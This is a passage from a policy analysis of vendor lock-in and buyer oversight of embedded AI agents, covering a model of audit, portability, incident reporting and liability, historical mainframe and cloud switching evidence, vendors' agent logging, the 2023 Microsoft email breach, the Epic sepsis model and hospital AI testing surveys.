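Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when a vendor meets a visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society. For example, a council could receive complete documentation for its housing agent and tick every box on its procurement checklist, but still have an agent that ranks some tenants wrongly.

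The worked example sets θ at 0.6, the minimum auditability at 0.2, and the remaining cost, sensitivity and penalty parameters at 1. With these values, removing all of the harm is best for society.

| Setting | Lock-in (s) | Independent audit (Δ) | Buyer's monitoring | Vendor's harm reduction | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower lock-in, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
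| Lower lock-in, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Cutting lock-in from 9 to 1 reduces expected harm by about 27%. Under the same equations, expected harm is about 0.21 for a buyer that can leave at no cost and about 0.42 for one that can never leave. Lock-in can thus double the harm in this example, but a buyer that is completely free to leave still faces a third of the original risk. Vendors would practise proxy compliance even without lock-in, because the evidence against them would still be incomplete.

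The zero in the last row comes entirely from the audit. Burnat and Davidson prove that an audit exposure of 0.419 would remove all the harm at any level of lock-in, and the table uses an exposure of 1. Even an exposure of 0.2 would reduce expected harm to about 0.19 for a buyer with s = 9, slightly lower than abolishing lock-in would.

Monitoring also falls to zero in the last row, because no harm remains to find. Low monitoring can therefore mean either that the buyer has given up or that the product is safe, and a regulator that counted only how often buyers test their agents could not tell which.

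### Four ways to change the vendor's incentives

Burnat and Davidson examine four policies: audit rights, portability, incident reporting and liability. Their effects fit into one equation for the vendor's harm reduction, which holds until no harm is left:

e = [λF × (H + Δ) + μρ + L] / k

H measures the pressure from evidence produced by the vendor's own auditability and the buyer's monitoring. μρ stands for incident reporting, L for liability, and k for the cost of reducing harm.

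Audit rights raise Δ, so they work even if the buyer has stopped monitoring. But their effect also depends on penalties, because the equation multiplies Δ by the penalty scale λF. If λF is zero, the vendor has no reason to fix any faults, even if an audit exposes all of them. Halving the penalties in the worked example raises the audit exposure needed to remove all harm from 0.419 to 1.019.

Documentation that the vendor controls adds to t, but only testing that the vendor cannot restrict adds to Δ. An audit clause in the council's contract would therefore count towards Δ only if the council could run its own tests and the findings led to a penalty.

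Portability is the ability to take data, settings and agent definitions elsewhere, and it lowers the switching cost, s. It affects the vendor only indirectly, by restoring the buyer's recourse and making monitoring worthwhile again. Burnat and Davidson find that it helps most when the buyer has much to lose from harm and its monitoring is good at producing evidence. A bank with an experienced model-testing team should therefore gain more from portability than a small council with two IT staff.

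Incident reporting gives the regulator evidence that does not depend on the vendor's cooperation. The policy's strength is μρ, where μ is the exposure that reporting creates and ρ is the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form. If only a fifth of incidents arrive in usable form, the policy has a fifth of its full strength, regardless of who the law requires to report. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents could work this way, though Burnat and Davidson stress that its effect depends on complete reports and credible sanctions.

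In the model, liability makes the vendor pay when harm occurs, without the separate evidence that the other penalties require. European law only partly matches this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault, but claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A separate proposal on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in October 2025, would only have made fault easier to prove.

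Burnat and Davidson call audit rights the strongest single lever in their model. Their equation gives audit rights less of an advantage than that suggests, because sufficiently strong incident reporting or liability would also remove all the harm. Portability could not, because s cannot fall below zero. Unlike audit rights, incident reporting and liability still work when λF is zero. Otherwise, the choice among these three depends on which one a government can make strong, which the model does not cover.

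### How far to trust the model

Burnat and Davidson say their example is illustrative and does not estimate the size of any policy's effect. The zero harm in the table, for instance, depends on the assumption that the last of the harm is cheap to remove. They also acknowledge that the model covers one vendor at one moment, so it leaves out reputation, renewals and rivals that might pay for the buyer to switch. The pricing theory suggests that timing and rivals matter a great deal to a locked-in buyer.

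Two other assumptions favour their result on auditability and monitoring. The first is that the buyer treats auditability as pass or fail, so the vendor gains nothing by exceeding the minimum. A council that awarded points in its tender for better logs and testing access would give vendors a reason to go further. The second is that the buyer sees how much the vendor has done to reduce harm before deciding how much to monitor. Real buyers seldom know this, and finding out is one of the main reasons to monitor.

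Burnat and Davidson also assume the formula δ/(1 + s) and do not derive it from how buyers behave. If the council's contract entitled it to automatic refunds for each proven error, its recourse might not shrink at all when leaving became harder. Public contracting provides some evidence that it usually does shrink. In *A Closer Look at Contract Accountability*, Girth (2014) surveyed local government managers across the United States about sanctions for poor performance. Strong sanctions were available, but dependence on the contractor and the burden of the process helped keep managers from using them. The survey covered public services generally and does not show how much lock-in weakens recourse.

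The size of the penalties is uncertain, and penalties for breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules cannot begin before December 2027. Until then, a buyer that wants its audits to affect the vendor must rely on other laws or on a penalty in its own contract, which it has to negotiate while it can still choose another vendor.

### Whether a locked-in buyer might monitor more

In the model, a buyer monitors only to collect evidence for a claim. The council also has reason to monitor because sampling the housing agent's rankings each week would let it move a wrongly ranked request up the queue before the tenant suffers. That benefit does not depend on being able to change vendors, and it may be larger for a locked-in council, which will face the agent's faults for longer.

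In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Customers who cannot leave have more reason to complain, but their complaints have less influence because they cannot threaten to leave. Hirschman did not settle which effect is stronger.

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested this with several million tweets to or about seven large US airlines. Passengers tweeted more when flights ran late, and the increase was greater where the airline dominated the local airport. In the sample of replies they examined, airlines were also more likely to answer customers from markets they dominated. Their explanation is that a dominant airline earns more from each customer and so has more to lose if one leaves. By the same reasoning, a software vendor that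 collects a large premium from the council should care about keeping the council as a customer.

This is only weak evidence about monitoring AI agents, because testing an agent takes skilled staff and access to its logs, while a tweet takes a minute. Also, many passengers at a dominated airport can still choose another airline, and in the theory behind the study, customers stop complaining if they cannot credibly threaten to leave.

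Evidence from governments is closer to the council's situation. Brown and Potoski (2003), in *Managing contract performance*, found that governments use a variety of monitoring techniques when they contract for services in conditions that risk failure. Those conditions differ from lock-in, but the finding counts against a simple claim that weak buyers stop monitoring. Together with Girth's survey, it suggests that a dependent institution may monitor its vendor closely but rarely penalize it. The vendor would then have little reason to improve, even though the buyer knew about the faults.

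To test whether switching costs weaken monitoring, researchers could follow the same institutions before and after a rule made switching easier, and compare them with similar institutions that the rule did not cover. Comparing heavily locked-in buyers with freer ones would not settle the question, since hospitals, for example, may find it hard to switch vendors but also monitor closely because mistakes can injure patients. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts that monitoring would rise after the rule, whereas it would fall if buyers monitor mainly because they are stuck. Researchers would need to record how often buyers tested their agents separately from how often they demanded repairs or compensation, since lock-in could reduce the demands without changing the testing.

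## What earlier lock-in in enterprise software shows

A customer may renew with its vendor because the product is still the best available, because leaving would cost too much, or because no other vendor makes an acceptable offer. Sales records don't show which reason applies. Economists and regulators have tried to tell the three apart since the 1970s, when most large organisations kept their records on mainframes, the big central computers of the time.

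### Federal mainframes

*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement* (Greenstein 1990) stud
ies mainframes that US federal agencies acquired between 1972 and 1983. Greenstein identified each office's purchases by comparing government inventories from one year to the next. The main analysis covers 559 purchases by offices that had systems from one vendor or none, and estimates how likely each office was to choose each of the five largest vendors.

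Government offices tended to buy from the same vendor again, but IBM did worse than expected. At offices that had only IBM systems, IBM won 175 of 310 purchases, or 56%, while Honeywell won 84% at its own sites. In the private sector, trade surveys put IBM's repeat rate at about 90% and its rivals' at 60% to 80%. A common explanation was that Jack Brooks, a congressman on the committee that oversaw computer purchases, favoured IBM's competitors.

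Greenstein found that much of the gap had a technical cause. Programs written for IBM's old 1400 series did not move easily to its newer 360 and 370 families, so an office with a 1400 faced a difficult conversion even if it stayed with IBM. An office with a 360 or 370 could upgrade and keep its programs.

We can turn the estimates into rough probabilities. Suppose five vendors are equally attractive apart from what the office already owns, that its newest machine is two and a half years old, and that the model's other terms make no difference.

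| System already in the office | Chance that its vendor wins the next purchase |
|---|---|
| None | 20% for each vendor |
| A system from a vendor other than IBM | 73% |
| An IBM 360 or 370 | 67% |
| An older IBM system only | 16% |

An incumbent with a compatible upgrade was more than three times as likely to be chosen as a vendor starting from nothing. Without a compatible upgrade, IBM had no measurable advantage from being the incumbent.

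Greenstein warns that a repeat purchase can reflect satisfaction as well as conversion costs, and that the data cannot fully separate the two. The quality of IBM's current products cannot by itself explain the compatibility result, because offices with old IBM machines and offices with new ones were choosing from the same IBM catalogue, yet one group stayed and the other left. The two groups may still have had different needs.

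The inventories list the winning vendors but not the other bidders. When agencies did compare bids, they typically added an estimated conversion cost to the price of an incompatible rival, so the rival had to undercut the incumbent by at least that amount. Agencies complained that central procurement rules gave these costs too little weight. In other cases, agencies held no competition. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that the extent of competition among vendors and the value of the purchase both influenced whether agencies sought competing bids.

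In *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, Greenstein (1997) found that the amount of equipment an office had from a vendor did little to predict its next choice, after accounting for IBM's different position. Having any system from the vendor mattered much more. This pattern fits one-time costs, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. Greenstein identified operating systems and application software as the main source of switching costs, and found that buyers created part of their dependence themselves through everyday decisions about programming and maintenance.

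### Companies that gave up their mainframes

Companies' later move away from mainframes complicates the case against vendors. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) followed American organisations as they adopted client/server computing, in which networks of smaller machines share the work. Their data covered more than half of the country's large-scale computing users, from their first use of the new technology to the removal of the last mainframe.

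They tested several explanations for why some users moved late, and rejected two popular ones, vendor lock-in and obstruction by IT departments. In a related working paper, Bresnahan and Greenstein emphasise the "internal" costs of adjusting an organisation to new technology. Companies had to buy the machines and also work out new ways of using them.

Those internal costs are still switching costs, but the vendor did not create them, and a rule requiring it to release data or lower its exit fees would not remove them. Many buyers also waited for client/server technology to mature, which reflects their judgement of the product rather than lock-in.

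### Cloud customers in the UK

The CMA's investigation of cloud services, which ended in July 2025, measured how often customers leave. These services rent out computing power, storage and tools for running software, a layer below the office suites and record systems that contain agents. According to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), UK customers spent £10.5 billion on them in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each supplied 30–40% of basic computing infrastructure, and Google supplied 5–10%.

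The summary puts the share of customers who switch provider each year at less than 1%, but the underlying estimate is far lower. The CMA's *Prevalence of switching methodology* matched customer lists from AWS, Microsoft and Google. It counted a customer as having switched if its spending with one provider fell by at least 85% from one year to the next and its spending elsewhere rose by at least 60% of the amount it had cut. Only about 40 of 36,000 to 47,000 customers met both conditions each year between 2020 and 2022, and they never moved more than 0.13% of the three providers' revenue in a year.

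The method misses migrations that take longer than a year, moves to smaller providers, and some customers whose names differ between lists. The result also depends on how the regulator matches and counts customers. A provisional version, the CMA's *Appendix H*, had put the rate at about 0.9% of customers. Both estimates are low, and the CMA relies only on their general size.

The customers who switched were mostly small. In 2020, the average switcher moved about $7,400 of spending, while the average customer on the lists spent about $103,000. The CMA suggests that these small customers may have simpler systems or have only been trying out a provider.

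One provider under investigation submitted its own switching figures, which deserve less weight. The provider has an obvious interest in showing that its customers switch freely. It counted a customer as lost when spending fell by 80% for three months and did not recover within six, so a seasonal dip could count as a departure. Its data also included many customers that had spent very little.

#### Why they stayed

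Some customers are loyal because they are satisfied. The CMA's *Customer views on egress fees* reports that several large customers told the regulator they had never considered leaving because they were content or had only recently become customers. One customer that had been "broadly satisfied" later said its provider had taken a harder line, giving less recognition to its existing business and putting more pressure on it to grow that business. A vendor that expected the customer to stay would behave this way, though one account cannot establish a pattern.

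Egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out, deterred fewer customers than the publicity about them might suggest. One customer said the fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill and that the main burden of switching was time and effort. Customers interviewed by the research firm Jigsaw also cited technical challenges more often than fees. The fees mattered more to organisations that stored a lot of data or wanted to use two clouds together. One customer put the cost of moving data continually between clouds at ten times what it would pay to leave once.

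AWS, Google and Microsoft began waiving fees for departing customers in 2024 in response to the EU's Data Act. Their standard terms gave customers 60 days to move. A financial institution quoted in the CMA's *Egress fees* expected a move to take 12 months and require about 1,000 employees, and a large supermarket said that even its simplest workloads took over a month. In 2026 AWS and Microsoft extended the waiver to UK customers leaving a single service, according to The Stack. Most customers said the difficulty lay in rebuilding software for another cloud, and neither concession reduces that work.

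#### Rivals at a disadvantage

Customers who needed Microsoft software also had weaker offers to choose from. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers for the same product. Microsoft withheld certain products from AWS and Google, and in most cases customers could not bring their existing licences to a rival's cloud. Some of the software ran disproportionately on Microsoft's cloud, and the difference was so large that the CMA attributed it at least partly to licensing.

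In such a case a rival does bid, but a price set by the incumbent forces it to bid high, so the buyer's choice is weak evidence of whose cloud is better. The same could happen with agents if a platform vendor charged outside agents for access to records that its own agent could read for free.

The evidence on price is indirect. Microsoft and AWS earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, yet prices rose for some cloud services and fell for others. The CMA calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above those in a well-functioning market. The 5% was an illustration, and the CMA did not estimate how much lock-in had added to customers' bills. It also cleared discounts for committing to a level of spending, a practice critics often blame, because rivals could profitably compete against them. Microsoft and AWS both criticized the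 CMA's report, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*.

### Software licences in American agencies

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, asked six agencies how similar licensing restrictions had affected their move to the cloud (*Cloud Computing*, 2024). Five said the restrictions had generally affected what they paid or which cloud provider they could choose. Some vendors, for instance, charged extra for using their software on another company's cloud.

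FedScoop reported that four of the six agencies (the departments of Justice, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, and NASA) had experienced or expected higher costs. Justice, NASA and the Social Security Administration described effects on their choice of provider or the design of their systems. The Office of Personnel Management reported no restrictive practices, but it used only one cloud provider and so was less likely to encounter them. Department of Defense officials had described the same effects on cost and choice to GAO (2023) a year earlier.

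These are officials' accounts, and some of the increases had not yet happened. They support the claim that licence terms make it more expensive to leave or mix providers, but they cannot show how often agencies would have moved without those terms.

GAO's findings about management are more relevant to oversight. None of the six agencies had fully assigned responsibility for identifying and managing restrictive licences, and they did not consider the task a priority, according to GAO's summary as reprinted by OrangeSlices AI. GAO made two recommendations to each agency. Veterans Affairs, which planned to spend about $985 million on software in fiscal year 2025, promised a working group to deal with the problem by September 2026 but had given no update when GAO followed up.

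An agency that does not track its licence restrictions will struggle to prove what they cost or to negotiate them away. Failure to track them fits the prediction that locked-in buyers monitor less, but shortages of staff and attention would produce the same result. The mainframe and cloud studies do not help here either, because they measured purchases, spending and customers' reasons for staying, not whether captive customers tested their systems less, saw fewer logs or waited longer for repairs.

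### Hospitals and governments that moved

Hospitals face some of the largest migration costs. In 2017 the US Department of Veterans Affairs decided to replace its patient record system with one from Cerner, now part of Oracle. It chose Cerner without a competition, largely because the military already used Cerner's system and the two departments needed to share records. In 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, estimated the cost at about $50 billion over 28 years. The department halted further rollouts in April 2023 after complaints about safety and reliability, when only five of its medical centres had moved.

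Changing systems does not have to harm patients. *Adverse inpatient outcomes during the transition to a new electronic health record system* (Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena, 2016) compared 17 American hospitals that introduced new systems with 399 others in the same areas, and found no significant increase in deaths, readmissions or safety incidents in the following 90 days. The study did not measure the money or staff time that kept care safe during the change, which a hospital would weigh before leaving its vendor.

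Munich is the best-known example of a government that left Microsoft and later returned. The city council voted in 2003 to replace Windows with Linux and to adopt free office software. By 2013 the city had moved about 15,000 computers and estimated its savings at more than €10 million. A study that HP produced for Microsoft claimed instead that the project had cost tens of millions more than staying would have. The city disputed the study's assumptions, and the study is weak evidence because Microsoft, which had lost the customer, paid for it. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at a cost of about €50 million for the new desktop system alone.

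Staff had complained about trouble exchanging documents with outside bodies, and some specialist programs ran only on Windows. Supporters of Linux blamed politics and the way the city organised its IT. Neither side suggested that Microsoft was the only bidder. Munich had an alternative and used it for years, but the organisations around it had not switched.

In 2024, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided to move about 30,000 workstations from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free alternative. By December 2025 it had converted nearly 80% of those outside the tax administration. Most of the rest depended on specialist software that needed Microsoft's programs. The state expected to avoid more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million on migration and development. On those figures the investment would pay for itself within a year, although the state has reason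 to present its own project well.

Some governments that want to switch vendors never receive a second bid. The European Court of Auditors found that the share of EU public tenders with a single bidder rose from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021. These figures cover all kinds of contracts, including roads and cleaning as well as software, so they indicate how common single bidding is but not how much of it comes from IT lock-in.

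### What carries over to embedded agents

The mainframe results suggest that a buyer's best chance to leave a vendor comes when the vendor makes it migrate anyway. Offices with an IBM 1400 faced a conversion whether or not they stayed with IBM, and IBM lost its advantage. Oracle's customers on older products are in a similar position now, since they have to move to its cloud to get the new agents. If much of that work would be the same with any vendor, this is when choosing a rival adds the least cost. A customer that asks about audit access only after moving will have missed that opportunity.

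Compatibility should matter at least as much for agents as it did for mainframes, because an agent depends on access to the platform around it. *The Effects of Compatibility on Buyer Behavior*, a study of network equipment sold between 1996 and 1998, concludes that vendors have strong economic incentives to offer broad product lines. An office suite or patient record system that comes with its own agents is a broad product line.

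The finding that the size of an installation hardly mattered may not apply to agents. Training staff on a platform is largely a one-time task, but each of the council's 40 configured agents has its own instructions, data and test cases, so moving 40 would take more work than moving four. But an agent's instructions are mostly in ordinary language, which is easier to move to another vendor than a program written for one 1970s operating system.

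Institutions also buy agents differently from mainframes. Federal agencies had to buy each mainframe separately, and often had to compare bids. Institutions often get embedded agents without a separate purchase, so low switching rates for agents would be even harder to interpret than those for cloud services.

#### Whether AI makes leaving cheaper

AI coding tools are the strongest reason to expect the old pattern of lock-in to weaken. They can now write, test and deploy software from a description, and they are good at the technical work that kept many cloud customers from switching, such as building the converters and connections a migration requires. Klotz recounts that in early 2026 investors feared companies would use these tools to replace purchased software altogether, and an index of American software and services shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter.

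How much this helps depends on how much of a migration is software work. Suppose that a third of the council's £1.5 million switching cost is software work, and that AI halves it. The total falls to £1.25 million, and the premium the council would tolerate on a three-year contract drops from about £551,000 a year to £459,000. If instead two-thirds is software work and AI removes 90% of it, the total falls to £600,000 and the premium to about £220,000 a year. The remaining cost is for retraining staff, reorganising work and checking that the new agents behave properly. Bresnahan and Greenstein's research suggests that such internal costs can hold an organisation back.

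Klotz similarly argues that cheaper development affects only the smaller part of the cost of in-house software. By a common estimate, operation, maintenance and eventual retirement account for 60–80% of what software costs over its life. Coding agents can take on some of the maintenance too, so this estimate is less reliable than it was. Klotz's argument is conceptual and doesn't draw on data from measured migrations.

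Vendors have the same tools, and Klotz expects them to use AI to personalise their products and connect them more closely to customers' work, which would raise switching costs again. A housing agent that has adapted to years of the council's corrections would be harder to replace than the software around it, unless the council could transfer those corrections to the replacement.

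## What a buyer can audit

An institution that suspects its agent of making mistakes first has to find out what the agent does. It can read the agent's records, test the agent on cases from its own work, inspect the vendor, or rely on an outside auditor's certificate. The vendor influences how much the institution can learn from each.

### From request to changed record

Suppose a tenant reports a broken boiler and a housing officer asks the council's agent to rank the request. The agent's software sends instructions and the tenant's message to the model, which is a model call. The model returns a request for the tenant's age, and the software looks it up in the housing database, which is a tool call. After a second model call, the agent uses another tool to write the ranking into the database. One click by the officer has produced two model calls, two tool calls and one changed record.

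If the ranking proves wrong, the council needs a record of the agent's steps between the request and the final ranking. Without that record, the council could not tell whether the agent failed to find the tenant's age or found it and gave it too little weight.

The table shows what customers of two vendors can see, according to current documentation. Agentforce is the agent product of Salesforce, whose platform holds customer records.

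| Step | Microsoft's Copilot and agents | Salesforce's Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Standard log gives the person, time and application; the text is in a separate store | The user's message, with tracing on |
| Documents the agent reads | Standard log lists each file and whether a policy blocked it | Retrieved passages, in the session view |
| Model calls | Standard log names the model and version; details of individual calls need an Agent 365 licence | Inputs and outputs, with tracing on |
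| Tool calls | Standard log names the plugins; details of individual calls need an Agent 365 licence | Each action, with tracing on |
| Changed data | Standard log lists files created or modified | The action that made the change, with tracing on |
| Computation inside the model | Vendor or model provider only | Vendor or model provider only |
| The same agent's behaviour at other customers | Vendor only | Vendor only |

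Once a customer enables auditing, Microsoft automatically creates the standard log for its own AI products at no extra charge. For other companies' AI applications, it charges by the number of records. The log identifies the version of the agent as well as the model, so a council could check whether a run of bad rankings began with an update.

The standard log identifies messages only by number. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, Microsoft stores the conversation separately, and compliance staff can open it through another product. The log also records changes to an agent's settings, but it omits some of the channels people use to reach agents. Tenants under FedRAMP, the US government's security approval programme for cloud services, do not get this logging.

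The detailed records come with Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. They cover each run, tool call and model call, with timings and errors. Microsoft starts storing them only when a customer buys a licence or begins a trial, so a council that subscribes after an incident cannot recover its records. Microsoft also deletes them after 30 days, so if a tenant complained six weeks after a wrong ranking, the records of that ranking would be gone.

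Microsoft's August licensing guidance (2026) gives a list price of $15 per user per month. If an agent has its own access rights, only its owner, sponsor or manager needs a licence, but if it borrows its users' access, each of those users needs one. The council would pay $7,200 a year to cover 40 agent owners, or $720,000 to cover all 4,000 staff. Staff on the E3 suite would first need E5 or two additional security products. Microsoft acknowledges that customers may struggle to work out whom to license because they cannot fully see which users interact with which agents. The guidance also lists "audit logs and eDiscovery for agent activity" both as included and as requiring a licence, so a buyer should ask which records it would get without paying.

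Salesforce includes more in the basic price. According to its *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?*, Salesforce no longer charges Agentforce customers for the data that tracing uses, though new custom dashboards still cost extra. The trace covers the user's input, the agent's planning decisions, its actions and the final output, but Salesforce records agents' actions only after an administrator turns the feature on (Salesforce, 2026). For buyers that want their own copy, the export tool retrieves one session per request and only sessions that began in the previous 72 hours, according to Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*.

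Some records are unavailable to buyers at any price. A customer may see a model's inputs and outputs, but only whoever runs the model has access to the computation in between. Only the vendor can compare results across customers. If 300 councils used the same housing agent and each noticed two odd rankings in a month, every council might dismiss them as chance, while the vendor could see 600 similar errors that month.

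### The 2023 breach of US government email

A 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service shows how much can depend on a log that customers pay for. That May, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email at American government departments and other organisations. It had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let the forged tokens open institutions' mailboxes too.

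The State Department noticed first, when its security team saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June. The next day the team received alerts from a rule its own staff had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The rule monitored a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens messages in a mailbox. The department had this log because it paid for G5, Microsoft's more expensive government licence, while organisations on cheaper licences lacked the log and could not have written the same rule.

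The alerts could have come from normal activity, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the department investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft then traced the access to forged tokens and identified other victims, which the State Department could not have done from its own log. The hackers had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

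The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, linked the group to China and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

In July 2023, under pressure from officials and members of Congress, Microsoft agreed to give customers on standard licences more of its logs. Redress Compliance's *License the audit trail, not every seat* (2026) counts three types of mailbox record that no longer require the more expensive licence. Microsoft also extended the time it keeps standard logs from 90 to 180 days, for records created on or after 17 October 2023.

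Keeping logs for a year still costs more, and whether Microsoft keeps a record that long depends on the licence of the person whose action created it. A council that bought premium licences only for its investigators would therefore be unable to look further back at what everyone else did. Redress Compliance, which advises buyers on licensing, estimates that for an organisation with 10,000 users, E5 for all staff costs about $2.39 million a year more than premium auditing for selected staff.

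The 180 days are also slightly too short for the EU AI Act, which will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for six months (at least 181 days). A buyer with a high-risk agent would have to pay for longer storage or export the records itself.

Microsoft has again put its most detailed records, this time of agents' actions, in a paid product. These records cost money to store and analyse, and a customer with a few simple agents may not need them. But the State Department could not have known that it would need MailItemsAccessed records. Salesforce has stopped charging for such records, which suggests that a large vendor can afford to include them.

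### What each kind of audit can establish

Logs show what the agent did in particular cases. The council could see that the agent opened a tenant's file at 10:14, used a certain version of the model and ranked the request as routine. Someone who knows housing repairs would still have to judge whether "routine" was right, because the log alone would not show that. Logs can also be incomplete. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a fault, which Microsoft corrected in 2025, that had left gaps in Copilot's audit records of the files it used.

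Someone also has to keep reading the agent's output. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, found that people review this output less critically as the agent proves useful. Salesforce offers a language model that scores every session using instructions the customer can edit. This lets a small team cover far more cases, but the team also has to check a sample of the scores because the scoring model can make mistakes too.

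Testing the agent on the buyer's own cases can show whether its answers are right. How much a test can reveal depends on the number and choice of cases. If an agent gets a share q of cases wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no errors is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the error rate is 2%, a test of 50 cases has a 36% chance of finding no errors. The council would need 149 cases to bring that chance below 5%.

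Random testing is a poor way to find a fault that affects a small group. Suppose that 5% of repair requests are in broken English, and that the agent misranks a fifth of these but ranks all others correctly. The overall error rate is 1%, and a random test of 150 requests has a 22% chance of missing the fault. A test of 20 requests in broken English would miss it about 1% of the time. The council can design that test only if it suspects where the problem is, which is one reason to read the logs and complaints first. Test results also apply only to the version tested, so the council has to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

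Inspecting the vendor can reveal things that logs and tests do not. Inspectors can ask engineers how they evaluate a new model before release, read internal incident reports and see whether other customers have had the same problems. They can find out whether the vendor follows a sensible process, but not how well the agent ranks this council's requests. Most buyers also lack the contractual right to inspect or the staff to do it well, and a vendor with thousands of customers could not host them all.

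A shared certificate avoids that problem, since one auditor examines the vendor on behalf of many customers. SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A buyer can learn from a SOC 2 report whether the vendor restricts access to customers' data, but not normally whether a housing agent treats some tenants unfairly.

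ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks, for instance, that it assesses AI risks and assigns responsibility for them. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified company can still sell an inaccurate agent.

Buyers also have to check which product a certificate covers. Agent 365 does not yet have the contractual status of Microsoft's core online services. Microsoft instead cites the SOC and ISO audits of the services that Agent 365 runs on. Those audits are relevant to how Microsoft stores the data, but they are weaker evidence about functions that exist only in Agent 365.

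### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of local testing involves a model that came with Epic's patient record software and predicts hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals acquired the model the same way they acquire embedded agents, as a feature of a platform they already had, although it does not take actions as an agent does.

Hospitals had little independent evidence about the model until researchers at the University of Michigan published a test in 2021. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) uses this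 result as an example of how a model can appear successful until someone tests it on different patients.

The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital, as Epic expected customers to do. In 2022 it released a revised version, which used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that uses such orders may only detect that a doctor already suspects an infection. Epic advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it.

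Finding the problem required comparing the original model's scores with what happened to the patients, so an accurate log of every score would not have been enough. The Michigan hospital had researchers who could make this comparison. Epic advises hospitals to train the model locally, so two hospitals may now run different versions, and neither can rely fully on the other's test.

### How many hospitals test their models

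American hospitals provide the best evidence on how often buyers test. The American Hospital Association surveys them every year on their use of technology, and in 2023 it began asking about AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports on a study of the 2023 responses. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Nearly four in five used models from the vendor of their patient records, and 24% used only that vendor's models.

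*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for 2024 and separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested some or a few.

| Local testing by hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, any models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
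| Bias, any models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch, any models | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring after launch, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

The earlier study's 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most models". Comparing its 61% with the 82% for 2024 would therefore suggest a large improvement that did not happen. The share of hospitals that test any models hardly changed, but those hospitals now test more of their models.

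Few hospitals said they tested nothing. In 2024, 15% said they did not know whether they had tested for accuracy, which accounts for most of those outside the 82%. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. The rise is so steep that it may partly reflect a change in how hospitals answered the survey. But a hospital that does not know who made a model will struggle to ask the right company for its test results.

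*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 46.7% of hospitals using predictive models in 2024 carried out all three checks on most or all of their models. At another 32.6%, none of the checks covered most of their models, though some of these hospitals did test a few.

Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves. About half responded in 2024, and the researchers adjusted for size, ownership and location, but hospitals that test their models may still have been more willing to respond. The survey also does not measure the quality of the testing, so a hospital that ran one quick check on each model counts the same as one that repeated the Michigan study.

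#### Generative AI

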